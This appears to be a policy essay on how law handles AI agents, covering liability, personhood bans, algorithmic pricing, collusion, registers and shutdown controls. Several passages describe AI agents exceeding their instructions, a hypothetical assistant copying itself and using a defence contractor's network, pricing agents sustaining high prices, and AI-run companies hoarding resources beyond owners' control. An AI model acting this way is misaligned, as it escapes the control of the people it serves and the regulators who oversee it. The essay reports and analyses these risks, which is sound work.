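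The right response is harder to determine when software trades at an absurd price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, left almost no offers on its market. The trading firm B2C2 had given its program a fallback price for that situation, and the program sold ether at 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. The buyers were customers whose positions Quoine's software was closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

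A court can set aside a contract if one side knew the other was making a mistake, but neither program knew anything. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead at what B2C2's programmer had known and expected. He had not chosen the price to exploit somebody's error, so the court upheld the sales and found that Quoine had broken its contract. One judge dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw those prices would have realised something had gone badly wrong.

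The majority's approach works when a person chose the price. If a trained AI agent chose it, a court would have no programmer's intentions to examine. Under an optional rule in the UN model law for such cases, a buyer cannot rely on something the seller's system did if the seller could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew or should have known that.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

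Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$650 plus interest and fees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites that ruling and an American one from the same year. In the American case, a judge allowed a claim against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

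Hadfield and Koh expect more difficulty when an agent exceeds its instructions. A person who appoints a human agent is bound only by acts within the authority she gave or appeared to give. An instruction such as "make $1 million" sets hardly any limits, so it is unclear what would exceed it. Courts also rarely hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. Blycha and colleagues answer that people need to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. Many cases of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, so a company that deploys one cannot claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable.

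They leave open whether to impose strict liability, under which the deployer pays even if it was careful. They warn that without a practical way to trace and insure the risk, strict liability would discourage firms from using agents at all. California is testing how much care developers owe the public in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, which alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

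From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new directive that makes producers of software, including AI, liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so it won't help a shopper whose AI agent booked the wrong flights.

American rules on electronic bank payments might leave that shopper worse off. If a customer gives someone access to her account and that person spends more than she allowed, official guidance treats the payments as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. It is unsettled whether software counts as such a person, but if it does, the customer bears the loss.

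### Warnings that no person sees

Much consumer law works by giving buyers information, such as the true cost of a loan or the amount of sugar in a cereal. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher point out that these rules assume a person is deliberating at some point in the transaction. If an AI agent switches someone's car insurance while she sleeps, no person reads the required information before the purchase.

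Agents could make disclosure more useful, because people skip most small print and software can read all of it. Sellers would have to publish the information in a form that software can use, and agents would have to give it the weight their users would. The shopping experiments give some reason to doubt that agents would do so, since the agents gave far too much weight to a platform's "overall pick" label. A right that doesn't depend on reading anything suits purchases made by agents better. In the EU, for example, people can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, even if software placed the order.

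Bartholomew and Becher propose standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that show which sellers an agent favours. They also want users to be able to take their agent's profile to a competitor, and to switch the agent off for buying decisions with personal or political meaning, such as choosing a gift or joining a boycott. Because the technology changes quickly, they propose that such laws expire unless legislators renew them.

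### Whether an AI can own property or run a company

No major legal system lets an AI own property in its own name, but companies can own property, so software might hold wealth through a company that no person controls. Ordinary corporations don't suit this purpose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Delaware, where most large American companies register, requires directors to be natural persons. British companies need at least one human director.

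The American limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible, because its members can write almost any management rules into its operating agreement. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) cites the law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that the rules for forming an LLC do not explicitly require a human. In Bayern's scheme, a person sets up an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides. The person then resigns, leaving a company with property, a bank account and no members. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, but Bayern thought the operating agreement could override this. Other scholars doubt that judges would accept it, and no court appears to have decided the question.

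In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers a program whose owner nobody can find, such as one that prepares tax returns and takes anonymous payments. Suppose each return costs $20 to prepare. The owner of an ordinary service who wants to keep $8 after a 20% tax on profit has to charge $30. The untraceable program pays no tax, so it can charge $28, make the same $8, and win customers.

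Fagan would assign such software a new owner. Software on a server that only one person or firm used would belong to that user. Software in a large provider's cloud would belong to whoever first gained decrypted access, and governments could pay a bounty if it was not otherwise worth capturing. This would turn an ownerless program back into taxable property, but only if somebody could break in. A reward for breaking in might also lead people to target programs whose owners are merely hard to reach.

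Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that people own and AI systems run. A contract or payment would count as an "A-corp's" only if it was made with the company's digital certificate, so every valid action would be traceable to an identifiable owner. AI managers would protect the company's money and computing power because they would need both for almost any goal, and badly run A-corps would run out of them. Fines and damages would therefore influence what the AI did, even if it didn't care about the law.

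This argument from selection also implies that an A-corp that reinvested its earnings would outgrow one that paid them to its owners, just as the more frugal economy outgrew the other in the example based on von Neumann's model. The owners would remain in charge only if they could force the company to pay out or close.

### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. Tennessee's governor signed a fourth such law in 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026, *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts related bills in twelve states. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). A Kentucky proposal would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability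 (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

These laws mostly confirm what is already the case, since American courts do not treat AI as a person. They would not clearly prevent an A-corp, where the company would be the legal person, or stop an LLC's human owners from letting software make every decision. Ohio's proposed ban on AI in leadership roles might prevent these arrangements.

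Supporters of these laws mainly want to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software, though some have religious reasons. Critics object that the laws settle a difficult question permanently. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost notes that none of the laws has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. He found that three states had copied Utah's list of 11 non-persons, which includes AI, the weather and astronomical objects.

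### Prices based on personal data

Since November 2025, a business in New York that uses a customer's personal data to set her price must tell her so, in wording the law prescribes. A retail trade association sued, arguing that the notice forced shops to express the government's opinion, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Law Decision Provides Map for Compliance*. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* reports that the rule survived the challenge. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, and she must give the business a chance to comply before seeking up to $1,000 per violation, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses* (2026).

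The best-known enforcement step so far is a letter to Instacart. The Attorney General, Letitia James, wrote to the company in January 2026 about its varying prices, according to LexBlog. The rule covers only prices based on personal data, so it did not apply if Instacart set its prices at random, as it said, even though some shoppers paid more than others for the same eggs.

Other legislators have gone further and passed bans, with exceptions for loyalty schemes and many discounts. The table shows where the law stood at the start of December 2026, based mainly on The National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and, for New York City, on Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026).

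| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Businesses must say when personal data set the price | In force since November 2025 |
| New York State | Ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices | Passed in June 2026, still unsigned on 24 November |
| New York City | Similar ban, plus a right to ask which data affected a price | Passed in November 2026, takes effect a year after signing |
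| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to raise one customer's price | In force since October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Ban for retailers and delivery services | Takes effect in July 2027 |
| Connecticut | Ban on rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data | In force since January 2026 |
| California | Ban on shared pricing software used in a conspiracy or forced on others | In force since January 2026 |

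Maryland's legislators narrowed their bill before passing it. An earlier version also covered higher prices charged to a group of consumers, so a shop that sorts its customers into groups may escape the ban. Customers cannot sue under the law, and a business that corrects a violation within 45 days avoids enforcement.

### What came of the RealPage lawsuits

The US Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents, but the company can still train its models on private lease data that is at least 12 months old. It also had to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and accept a monitor for three years. Rico (2025), of the Associated Press, reported that RealPage paid no damages and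 admitted no wrongdoing.

Gail Slater, who led the department's antitrust division, defended the terms, calling them "as good as any relief we would get", according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025). People on opposite sides expected little to change. The law firm Taft's note for landlords, *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, advised them to carry on mostly as usual. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* called the deal a "green light" for algorithmic price-fixing. Researchers could test this by checking whether rents fell more after the software changed in areas where many landlords use it than in areas where few do.

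Tenants also sued, and 26 landlords agreed in October 2025 to pay them about $141 million in total. That is less than 4% of the White House economists' estimate of what the software cost renters in 2023 alone, though the estimate is uncertain and the case did not cover every renter. The judge approved the federal settlement about three and a half years after ProPublica's article.

Since December 2025, New York has also banned the use of such software to set residential rents. RealPage sued on free-speech grounds, and the state agreed to hold off enforcing the ban (Mondaq, *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*). The case was still pending in April (Dixon, 2026, *RealPage Flags Justices' Therapy Ruling In NY Law Challenge*).

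### Proving an agreement that nobody made

The plaintiffs who sued RealPage could show that landlords had given their private data to one company. Plaintiffs usually have less evidence. American law forbids agreements to fix prices, but merely charging the same high price as a rival is not an agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued had not alleged that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

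California's new law covers software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, including public data (Alston & Bird, 2025). Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts tending to rule out independent action. But they must still show that the firms conspired or that someone forced others to adopt the prices, so Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may add little to what was already illegal. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, two firms' copies of GPT-4 kept prices high after receiving each other's prices. Those copies might count as shared software, but the experiment involved no conspiracy or coercion.

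European courts have interpreted agreement somewhat more broadly. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system that had told travel agencies it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The court held that the message alone did not prove an agency had joined in, but that judges could presume it had if it knew of the message and did not distance itself. The same year, Britain's competition authority fined a seller of posters £163,371 for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other on Amazon, an agreement that people made and software carried out. European Commission guidelines from 2023 treat a firm as responsible for its pricing algorithm's conduct, as it would be for an employee's, but they do not settle whether an algorithm's learning to avoid a price war amounts to an agreement.

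A regulator could instead look at prices. The computer scientists Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang propose comparing a seller's profits with what it could have earned by pricing differently against its rivals' recorded prices. In the earlier example of two firms charging 1.92, either could have earned 7.3 more per period by cutting its price to 1.66. A competitive seller would not keep passing up that profit. A firm charging the competitive price of 1.47 would pass the test, but a seller that had misjudged demand could fail it, and the regulator would have to know each firm's costs.

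A columnist in Mint worries instead that existing legal doctrine on agents' collusion may be too broad. Shops have always watched one another's prices, and a rule against responding to them would also forbid price cuts. Rules about how sellers publish prices can also help them coordinate increases. Since 2001, petrol stations in Perth, Australia, have had to announce each price a day ahead and keep it for 24 hours. The economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that BP used the published prices to lead its rivals into coordinated increases, and margins rose.

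### Sandbox economies

Regulators could also shape a market before anything goes wrong. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged unplanned, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a vast, permeable one to emerge by accident. In such an economy, a crash like the one in May 2010 could hurt people who had never used an agent.

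One possible remedy is a separate currency for agents. Suppose the agents in a market hold 1 million tokens in total, and an exchange converts at most 20,000 a day into dollars. If a faulty program took 500,000 tokens from other agents, it could convert only 20,000 on the first day, which would give the operators time to return the rest. The limit would also delay honest users, since a seller that had earned 60,000 tokens would need at least three days to convert them.

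Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless to people. They also say that no single company or user controls permeability, so limiting it would take collective action. The x402 payment system has developed as they expected. Agents there pay in dollar stablecoins, and no quota like the one in the example slows a loss. But too strong a barrier would make an agent market depend less on people's dollars, bringing it closer to a closed economy.

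### Registers, limits and stop buttons

Any rule about agents depends on knowing whose agent did what. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve the internet connection and consults other companies' agents. Months later the FBI calls because an agent in the chain had used a defence contractor's network, and by then several of the agents no longer exist. Linking every action to a responsible person would resemble banks' duty to know their customers. Blycha and colleagues note that current technical standards can be used to verify that an agent has permission to use a system, but not to identify who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose an independent register, legal checks on each act as it happens, and a way to withdraw an agent's authority. Their design is untested, and they list validating it among the open questions.

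Registration would also depend on knowing who owns the companies behind the agents. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule, little more than a year old, that required them to report their real owners to the federal government. Hadfield and Koh add that regulators would have to decide how long an agent's record should last. A record would protect nobody if an agent could erase or fake it, but a permanent blacklist might punish an agent for an accident.

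Financial regulators have the most experience with limits on software. They introduced trading halts after the 2010 crash. American brokers must also block orders above preset limits, and since 2018 EU rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Regulators fined Knight $12 million.

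In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible, and a trading program sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million. The automatic limits worked better than the warning but were far too loose.

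Limits on shopping agents come mostly from companies. Google's payment protocol, for example, has users sign a digital mandate that states what an agent may buy. Legislators have been reluctant to require shutdown controls for AI models. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and the law he signed a year later does not include that requirement. Illinois copied the later law in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

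### When approval becomes a formality

Tomašev and colleagues think live human oversight will often be impossible, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. Even an agent that made only 10,000 decisions a day would need seven full-time reviewers, since a person who spends 20 seconds on each decision can check 1,440 in an eight-hour day.

Firms tend to shorten human review instead. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argued that such rules can make faulty software seem acceptable, because a person appears to be in charge.

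Approval works better when people can answer the question they are asked. European banks must ask customers to confirm many electronic payments, usually on their phones, and a customer knows whether she has just bought a pair of shoes. In 2024 the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply, though other differences between those payments may explain part of the gap. Someone checking an agent's choice among 300 sellers would have to repeat the search. Asking people to approve large or unusual purchases would use their attention where it helps most.

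### Moving away, and the cost of strict rules

Critics of regulation warn that firms will move to places with looser rules. When Sweden doubled its tax on share trading in 1986, about 60% of trading in its 11 most active shares moved to London. Britain has taxed share purchases for much longer without losing its market, because the tax applies to shares in British companies wherever they are traded.

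As with the British tax, a seller that wants customers in New York cannot escape the pricing laws by moving its servers. Rules on who may control a company are easier to avoid. American states generally recognise companies formed in other states, so a single state that allowed memberless LLCs could supply them to the whole country, whatever Ohio or Utah had decided.

Strict rules can also do harm where they apply. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the months after the law took effect, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and the supplier market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. A costly rule for AI agents could likewise protect the firms it was meant to restrain. The rule might still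 be worth having, as many supporters of the GDPR would say of that law, but legislators would have to weigh the loss of competitors against its benefits.

### Whose consent a law expresses

In New York, organised interests have had a say at every stage of the pricing legislation. Early versions of the bills would have banned electronic price labels in large food and drug shops (Regulatory Oversight, 2026, *Algorithmic and Surveillance-Based Pricing in State AGs' Crosshairs*). Lawmakers later dropped that ban (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). While the governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering the remaining legislation, a business association launched a six-figure campaign against it, arguing that it would prevent some discounts. James's office replied that voters had just delivered "a mandate for affordability" (Clark, 2026,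 *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). An election result is weak evidence of what voters think about one pricing rule, because they choose between candidates on many issues at once.

In November Hochul vetoed another bill, passed almost unanimously, that would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), though this does not prove that lobbying caused the veto. Hochul said the bill was too broad and might violate free-speech protections. Companies have already used the free-speech argument in court against two of the state's pricing laws.

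Political scientists disagree about how much such pressure generally matters. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 US policy proposals with opinion polls and found that the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect on what became law, once they allowed for the views of rich people and interest groups. Omar Bashir, Peter Enns and others have criticised the method. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of the same proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often when they disagreed. On that evidence, average citizens often get the laws they want, but partly because richer people want them too.

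A lopsided vote does not prove public consent either. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its AI personhood bill 94 to 2, but such bills share much of their text across states and have met almost no organised opposition. Few voters have probably considered whether a program should be able to own an LLC. The Oklahoma bill did not become law, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the state passed almost no AI rules this year.

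Most of these laws concern prices, labels and liability. No legislature appears to have enacted an automation tax like the one in the layoff model, and few have voted on the pace of AI development, though most Americans tell pollsters it is too fast. New York has come closer than most. Hochul imposed a temporary halt on large new data centres and campaigned for re-election on it. This year legislators also passed a stricter version, which technology firms strongly oppose, and she has until the end of December to sign or veto it.
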